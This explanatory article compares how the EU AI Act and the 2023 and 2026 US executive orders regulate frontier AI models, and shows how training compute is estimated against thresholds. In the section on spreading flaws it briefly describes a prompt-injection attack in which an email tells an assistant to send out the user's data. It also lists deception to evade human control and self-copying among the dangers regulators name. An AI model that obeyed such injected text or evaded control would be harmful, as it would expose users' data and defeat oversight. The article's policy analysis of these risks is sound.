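# How the EU AI Act and US executive orders oversee the training and evaluation of the largest AI models

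## The rules and the bodies that apply them

The European Union's AI Act and two US executive orders place the most capable general-purpose AI models under closer government scrutiny than other AI. The AI Act covers AI in general, and most of it concerns particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A separate part of the Act covers the large models on which many of those systems run, and it places the heaviest duties on the few companies that make the most capable ones.

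In the United States, presidents have dealt with the largest models through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order) on 2 June 2026. In writing about large models from before June 2026, "the US executive order" almost always refers to the 2023 order, but in later writing it can refer to either.

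### How a large model is made, and when a government can look

Developers make a large model in stages. In pre-training, they use thousands of chips to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it can predict the next piece of material well across an enormous collection of text, code and images. In post-training, they train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks where a person or a program scores its attempts, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses certain requests. They then release the model, often in steps, first to a few partners and then either to customers through the developer's own servers or to everyone as a downloadable file of weights, which nobody can take back. A government could examine the process at any stage. Before and during training, officials can ask what the developer plans and how well it guards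 the weights, but they have no finished model to test. Between training and release, they can test the model, though by then the weights exist and could be stolen. After release, they can collect reports of what went wrong.

The three texts apply at different stages. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called for reports on training that was under way or planned. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The AI Act covers the longest period. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The company must still report serious incidents after release.

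### Terms and triggers

The Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the company sells it. A chatbot is an AI system built on such a model, and the Act has separate rules for systems and models. The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider"; the US texts use the term "developer". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

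A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. It is easily confused with computing speed, which chip makers advertise in operations per second. A data centre running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach a total of 10^25 in about 28 hours and 10^26 in a little under 12 days. In 2023 the White House defined a floating-point operation slightly more broadly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and its thresholds also counted operations on whole numbers.

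An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the flaws they find. A red-teamer might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to discuss nerve agents despite its refusals. Under the 2023 order's definition, red-teaming often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

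Each text has its own trigger for closer scrutiny:

- The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a "model with systemic risk" when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
- The 2023 order, until the Commerce Department set conditions of its own, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
- Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.

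### A regulation and an executive order

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies to companies directly, in all member states, from the dates set in its text. National parliaments do not first have to turn it into national law, as they must with an EU directive. The Act's duties for models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a provider in California that does so has the same duties as one in Paris.

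To amend or repeal a regulation, the Commission has to propose the change, and the European Parliament and the Council (where ministers of the member states sit) both have to agree to it. This can take more than six months even under time pressure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made what its text calls targeted amendments to the AI Act, and the work was urgent because the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start that August. The EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, and two advisory committees gave theirs in March and May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The Commission can change a few technical details by itself, including the compute figure, unless Parliament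 or the Council objects.

An executive order has a narrower reach. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes executive orders as directives by which the president requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. So to bind a private company, the president has to instruct an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted by statute. Biden did this in a 2023 order that gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The order also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on US cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers.

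The 2026 order has no equivalent. Its section on large models directs agencies to design a voluntary framework, and a closing clause bars them from using that section to create a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer that declines to take part does not breach the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists this as a possible gap in coverage.

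The US government can still use statutes to compel AI developers where an executive order leaves their cooperation voluntary. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, recounts how the government took an Anthropic model offline in the summer of 2026 using its authority over exports, which did not require an executive order on AI models.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day he took office, as one of 78 executive actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Congress did not vote on the revocation, and the revoking order contains no argument about AI. However, Trump told two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it, which implies that agency actions did not all end with the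 orders. He also informed Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency over malicious hacking, first declared in 2015 and one of the foundations of the 2023 order, remained in effect.

A president can, however, act faster by executive order than the EU can by legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later. Biden's executive order set a 90-day deadline, which passed in January 2024.

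### Timeline

The EU dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments. They also draw on the Commission's account of its enforcement powers and the Act's rule for older models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the 2023 order |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties to start later |
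| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs the 2026 order |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, enters into force |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline under the 2026 order for the classified test and the voluntary framework |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begin, fines included |
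| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line |

The 2023 order ended six months before the EU duties started, so no developer ever had to report a training run to the US government under the order while also being subject to the EU duties.

Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026, which matters when judging a company's conduct during that year. The Commission says most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties.

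The American deadline of 1 August 2026 passed without a published framework, and Spencer Fane wrote at the end of that month that the administration had missed it. The framework was still not public on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### What the 2026 amendment left unchanged

In the amending Regulation, the European Parliament and Council delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise such systems were not ready in time. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

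The amendment does not delay the duties on general-purpose models. It rewrites points (a) and (c) of Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, and adds a point (d). It leaves point (b) unchanged, so the duties on general-purpose models still apply from 2 August 2025. Nor does it amend Articles 51 to 55, which cover the classification of models with systemic risk and the duties of their providers. A provider that put off compliance until 2027 because of headlines about the delay would have been in breach in the meantime.

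The amendment affects these models by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. Instead, the Commission consults the board of member-state representatives, assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on a code that passes. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) add that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so signing the Code does not settle whether a provider has complied.

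The other change widens the sole competence of the Commission's AI Office over AI systems, which now extends to systems built on a model from the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. For those systems, new Articles 75a to 75d give the Office detailed powers to inspect premises, demand information and impose fines. The Commission keeps the sole competence it already had over general-purpose models, and the amendment does not change the powers over those models in Articles 88 to 94.

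### The bodies

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The European Commission set it up within its department for communications networks, content and technology, so it is not an independent agency. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

In the United States, the 2023 order required developers to report to the Commerce Department. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists five companies with such agreements: OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and more recently Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2026 order gives the deciding role to the National Security Agency, an intelligence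 agency within the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks.

The lead agencies changed along with the purpose. In 2023 the Secretary of Commerce was in charge of the reporting rules. In 2026 the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work on large models, and Commerce is one of several offices they consult. The Congressional Research Service views the 2026 order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. A model could meet the 2023 order's definition because of dangers involving biological weapons or evasion of human control, as well as hacking, whereas the 2026 order's test measures only cyber capabilities.

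## Why only the largest models are singled out

Three months before Biden signed the 2023 order, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for special rules on a few "frontier" models, meaning highly capable models, trained on broad data, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They argued that such abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, that developers cannot reliably stop misuse once many people have access, and that the abilities spread fast through open release, imitation or theft. For example, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on several websites within a week of its announcement in February 2023, although Meta had offered access only to researchers who applied. Rules for particular uses, such as AI in policing or power grids, would miss part of this danger because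 criminals and hostile governments do not submit to inspections as a power company does.

The authors disagreed about where to draw the line. One option was to cover models that could do specific dangerous things. This ties the rule to its purpose, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. Some preferred to cover any model more capable than existing ones, dangerous or not. The 2023 order's definition follows the first option, and the AI Act's is closer to the second.

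### The official reasons

In a 2023 executive order, the White House defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition includes three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All three are on Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous abilities, the last in almost the same words. Their paper also mentioned 10^26 FLOP, the figure later used in the order, as a way to identify models beyond any yet trained. A model with the underlying ability meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse to discuss topics such as nerve agents.

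The AI Act singles out models by comparing their capabilities with those of other models. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65), on which Article 51 relies, defines a systemic risk as one specific to those capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Recital 111 links the two definitions with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and adopts training compute as an initial approximation of capability.

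Because the test is relative, a model could in principle leave the category without changing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, accepts that the covered models may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts.

The Act's *Recital 110* lists the dangers, and its list is much longer than the one in either US order. Under *Recital 112*, developers are expected to know early that a model will cross the threshold, because they set aside computing power well before training. *Recital 113* covers models that the Commission learns about late.

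President Trump gave narrower reasons in the 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its first section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and says that advanced AI strengthens the country but brings "new national security considerations". Its stated policy is to harden computer systems, protect intellectual property from theft and develop American AI. The order also treats the covered models as useful tools, and Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

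| Danger named | AI Act, recital 110 | 2023 order, definition of dual-use foundation model | 2026 order, sections 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss or evasion of human control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Yes | No | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No |
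| Disinformation and threats to democracy | Yes | No | No |

Biden raised discrimination and disinformation in the 2023 order, but as problems of AI in general. Neither was a criterion for being a dual-use foundation model, although the three serious risks in the definition were examples, not a complete list.

### How the EU arrived at two tiers

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained nothing on general-purpose models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how lawmakers came to include them. Member states take turns chairing the Council, and each chair went further than the last. Slovenia proposed leaving general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France added some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech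 Republic then proposed the full set of high-risk duties. Parliament went furthest in June 2023, with duties for every "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large model that others can adapt.

By 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed to have settled on tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models only. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, but it and the Council still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. The final text partly satisfied both, since Article 51 contains the compute figure and the Commission can amend it.

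The plan nearly collapsed in the second week of November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said afterwards that he would have put the chance of success that day at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

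According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), the three governments instead wanted developers to publish model cards, which explain how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers would also follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, told Brussels Signal (*Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules*, 2023) that self-regulation was not an adequate answer to the concerns about high-impact systems.

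On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but softened them. It proposed model cards for all general-purpose models, extra monitoring for those with systemic risk, and codes of practice to explain how to comply. It did not mention sanctions. After a first session of 22 hours on 6 and 7 December, the negotiators provisionally agreed on something close to it, as Agence Europe reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. The Council of the EU's press release on the overall deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), describes transparency duties for all foundation models and a stricter regime for "high impact" ones, whose performance is "well above the average". The overall deal also restored fines for breaches of the Act's obligations, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

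So the upper tier is narrow for reasons of industrial policy as well as safety. The October plan would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them outside Europe, but critics still objected that it would hold back European ones.

### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers discover much of what a general-purpose model can do only after training it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that overall performance improves smoothly with more compute and data, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, sometimes appear suddenly. Other researchers dispute these jumps. Even without them, nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. Recital 111 contains the same premise,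 that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only once it is on the market.

There is good reason to start oversight with the most capable models, because they are the most likely to have unexpected abilities. A model a year behind the leaders will mostly have abilities that people have already found in earlier models.

A model can develop a dangerous ability that its developer did not plan. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026, for hacking. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A regulator watching only for companies that set out to build hacking tools would have missed this skill. But Anthropic noticed it before any public release, so the case gives little evidence about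 whether such an ability can go undetected.

The size of the surprise is disputed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could do the same to well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. That is a real jump, but someone following the trend would have expected such a model by about November 2026.

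### Flaws that spread

A flaw in a widely used model can turn up in every product built on it. Anderljung and colleagues describe an attack on email assistants in which a harmless-looking message contains instructions for the model to send out the user's data. If a thousand companies sell assistants built on the same vulnerable model, all of their products may have this weakness. Few of those companies can retrain the model, but its developer can fix it for all of them. Recital 110 includes an extreme version of this risk, a chain reaction that affects "an entire city".

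This is a fairly weak argument for covering the *largest* models, though, because how far a flaw spreads depends on how many products use the model, and a small, cheap model can easily be more popular than an expensive one. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act ties risk to reach as well as capability. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can use that criterion to designate a model below the compute threshold, whereas neither US definition includes the number of users.

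### Who pays for testing, and who does it

Good tests are expensive. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside testers to have expertise, deep access, money and time, because a shallow audit creates false assurance. The company that trained a model can probably pay for such testing, but a company that adapts that model for dentists cannot. In early 2025 the European Commission cited an estimate that training a model at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and it counted only "a handful of companies" with models in the category. The Commission said everyone else can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

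The argument holds only while capable models remain expensive to make. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could train one, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and defend against dangerous uses.

The developers who can afford these tests also have a reason not to run them thoroughly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in Normal Tech. A developer that works hard to turn its own model into a weapon may discover a misuse that it cannot prevent, and it must then admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this kind of testing.

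Governments have few people who could take over evaluating models. This shortage affects anyone who has to run such a scheme, though Recitals 110 to 113 do not mention it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments on the 2026 order from staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with the number and speed of new models, and notes that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. O'Brien adds that federal hiring and security clearance are slow. A team that spent the order's full 30 days on each model would evaluate about twelve a year.

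That argument supports a short list but doesn't determine which models belong on it. A regulator with twelve places could give some of them to the most widely used models. Bearman would also lengthen the list by letting qualified outside evaluators share the work. O'Brien worries about models that never reach the list. Companies use their most capable models internally, often long before releasing them and sometimes without ever doing so, and he wants the National Security Agency to count those too.

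### Regulating uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more technical version of the three governments' objection. With few exceptions, they argue, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. A phishing email is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious web page or attachment. The model writing the email has no access to either, so it could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make the same argument about biology, where any biologist might ask most of the questions that a would-be bioterrorist might. On this view, the best defences are outside the model, such as email scanners and blocklists of web addresses.

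Cullen O'Keefe, also a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The AI Act combines both approaches, with separate rules for uses and for models, so the dispute in the EU is about whether the rules for models add enough to be worth having.

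Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to testing models than their title suggests. They accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. They also want red-teaming to provide early warning of what attackers can do with the latest models, such as automating a whole cyberattack, from studying the victim to hiding the traces. AISI's tests of the Mythos Preview model, run before the public had access to it, come close to this kind of warning.

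The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the claim that examining a model on its own reveals little, but it does not weaken the point about context. A hospital can use the same skill as an intruder to find a flaw in its network first, which is why the 2026 order promotes access for hospitals. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor rated the added risk from openly released models in automated vulnerability detection as low. Two years later Epoch AI still could not tell how much Mythos Preview had improved vulnerability detection, because spending on it had risen at the same time.

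### Small and specialised models

Some of the most alarming results come from models that no threshold for large general-purpose models would catch. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who told a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules possible. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues still leave narrow models out of their definition. They reason that people who build a model to maximise toxicity intend or at least foresee the harm, so more targeted law can deal with them. They add that legislators should urgently fill any gaps in that law.

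This reply is only partly convincing, because the system in the example was designed to find medicines. The danger came from a later user with a different aim, which is the difficulty the paper describes for general models.

The three texts leave different gaps. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biology models. Under the 2026 order, a small model could qualify by hacking well enough, but not by designing toxins. The AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model works with biological sequences, but only if the model is general-purpose.

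A related objection is that smaller general models can already do what the largest do. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos Preview as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* reports the view that small open models can do so "with the right setup", though much of the result may then come from the setup. The evidence on exploiting flaws goes against LeCun, since Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5, a leading rival that matched it on several other hacking tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes part of Mythos Preview's lead to its being larger than Anthropic's earlier models.

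The objection to singling out only the largest models grows stronger over time. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one to two years. If the EU's threshold rises with the state of the art, cheaper models will acquire today's worrying abilities and remain below it. A fixed standard of danger, like the one in the 2023 definition, would instead cover more models every year, until the testers could not keep up. A narrow scope mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

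### The effect on the leading firms

Critics complain that special rules burden the leading developers, and also that the rules protect them from competition. Mistral and Aleph Alpha made the first complaint in 2023, although neither was then among the leaders. A threshold spares small companies at the start, but a challenger takes on the extra duties just as it begins to catch up, and it has less money than the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that any compliance cost slows innovation somewhat. They thought a narrow scope kept the slowdown small, because most companies build on models that someone else has already tested.

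Their paper also takes the second complaint seriously. A licensing system could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and regulators who depend on those companies for expertise may come to share their interests. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which shows how close the two groups are. None of the three texts requires a licence to train or release a model, which removes the most direct route to entrenchment.

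The risk of capture is harder to judge, especially under the 2026 order. Developers help design the framework and choose the trusted partners that get early access. Because the test is classified, a competitor cannot check whether the threshold favours an established company. Brianna Rosen raised a similar concern on the day Trump signed the order, writing that confidence in the scheme would depend on balancing secrecy against transparency and oversight by Congress.

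## Working out a model's training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute from its own records with a short multiplication, whereas outsiders cannot check a model against the 2026 order's classified test. The AI Act and the 2023 order both set thresholds for training compute, but the order gave no method for counting it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods, which work equally well for the American threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

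### Counting from the architecture

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, meaning the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, which are pieces of text (usually a short word or part of a longer one). D includes repeats. One model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

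The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works back through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters. It takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six.

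Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below both the EU line of 10^25 and the 2023 order's line of 10^26. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out differently:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold but well below the American one. The figures are for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

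The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference for Llama, because only about 5% of its training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, about 6% more than the formula gives. A developer that trains mostly on very long texts should do the detailed calculation. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines limits the formula to models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This test is little help, because for an input of 131,000 tokens the threshold is about 11,000 parameters, and any modern language model has far more. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, rather than its number of parameters.

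### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no details of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, from the manufacturer's data sheet.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed which the chips actually achieved on average.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H is a weighted average across the types.

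Meta trained the 405-billion model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so together they could in theory reach 1.6 × 10^19. At a utilisation of 39.5%, the sustained speed is 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing each total by that speed shows when a run on such a cluster would reach it:

| Total (FLOP) | What it marks | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
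| 10^23 | The Commission's indicative line for a general-purpose model | 4.3 hours |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | The 70-billion example | 11 days |
| 10^25 | The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 18 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | The 405-billion example | 69 days |
| 10^26 | The 2023 order's line for general models | 181 days |

With 100,000 of the same chips at the same utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about 30. (The 2023 order had a separate threshold for computing clusters, which concerned their speed.)

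Under the guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

Utilisation is the easiest term to get wrong. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish, and Erben and colleagues say utilisation is usually 20% to 60% for language models. The Commission assumed 50% in its examples. Monitoring software often uses the same name for a different measure, the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all. This can be close to 100%, and using it in the formula would more than double the result in the Llama example.

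Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so a developer that trains in an 8-bit format but looks up the 16-bit speed will report about half the true total. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so switching to the faster format makes the run reach the threshold sooner without lowering the count.

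### How accurate the figure has to be

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as their best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission expects providers to make a first estimate before the main pre-training run begins, because they must notify it soon after learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

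With a 30% margin of error, a model estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below the EU threshold. The guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate itself, so a provider that expects 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission on that basis. It does have to keep monitoring its compute use for as long as it develops the model.

The choice of method can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer near the threshold could get 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, and the guidelines would let it choose either. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would typically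 be within about 20% of each, but the Commission did not adopt this. A developer with complete records should see a smaller gap than outsiders working from published figures, but doing both calculations takes little work, and a large difference usually indicates a mistake.

### What counts towards the total

For the EU line at 10^25, the total is cumulative. As a general rule, providers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex to the guidelines covers the common cases, and the Commission may change the list of exclusions as the technology develops:

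| Compute spent on | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training material made by a model) that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
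| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns by imitation (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

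For the lower line at 10^23, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.

Synthetic data can decide the outcome. Suppose that one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the 70-billion example came from the 405-billion model, which generated five trillion tokens so that the developer could keep the best fifth. Generating text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token:

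2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the original 6.3 × 10^24 gives about 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the smaller model over the EU threshold. If the developer mistakenly counted only the tokens it kept, it would get 7.1 × 10^24 and conclude that the model was under the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines would also let the developer exclude the whole 4.1 × 10^24 if the synthetic data were publicly accessible.

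The example is somewhat large but not absurd. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind staff, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. The article also describes the 2023 order as covering pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. On that reading, the same model could have a lower total under the order than under the EU AI Act.

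Erben and colleagues had advised against counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because any developer can train on such data, much as on text written by people, and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. But they acknowledged that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital.

Merging models also increases the training compute that counts. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, trains two specialised versions of it with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each and then averages their weights, the merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base only once. This is not explicit in the guidelines, but it seems the only sensible reading. For a large model assembled from several smaller ones, the study suggested using the largest component's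 compute instead of the sum, but the Commission's rule has no such exception.

Compute used to train a model after its release also counts. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if it sells a later version under a new name. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold a year later through further training.

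### How the count goes wrong

In a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token, P has to be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct total is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the guidelines define P as the total number of parameters. They say that the formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but a reader who copies only the formula will miss that.

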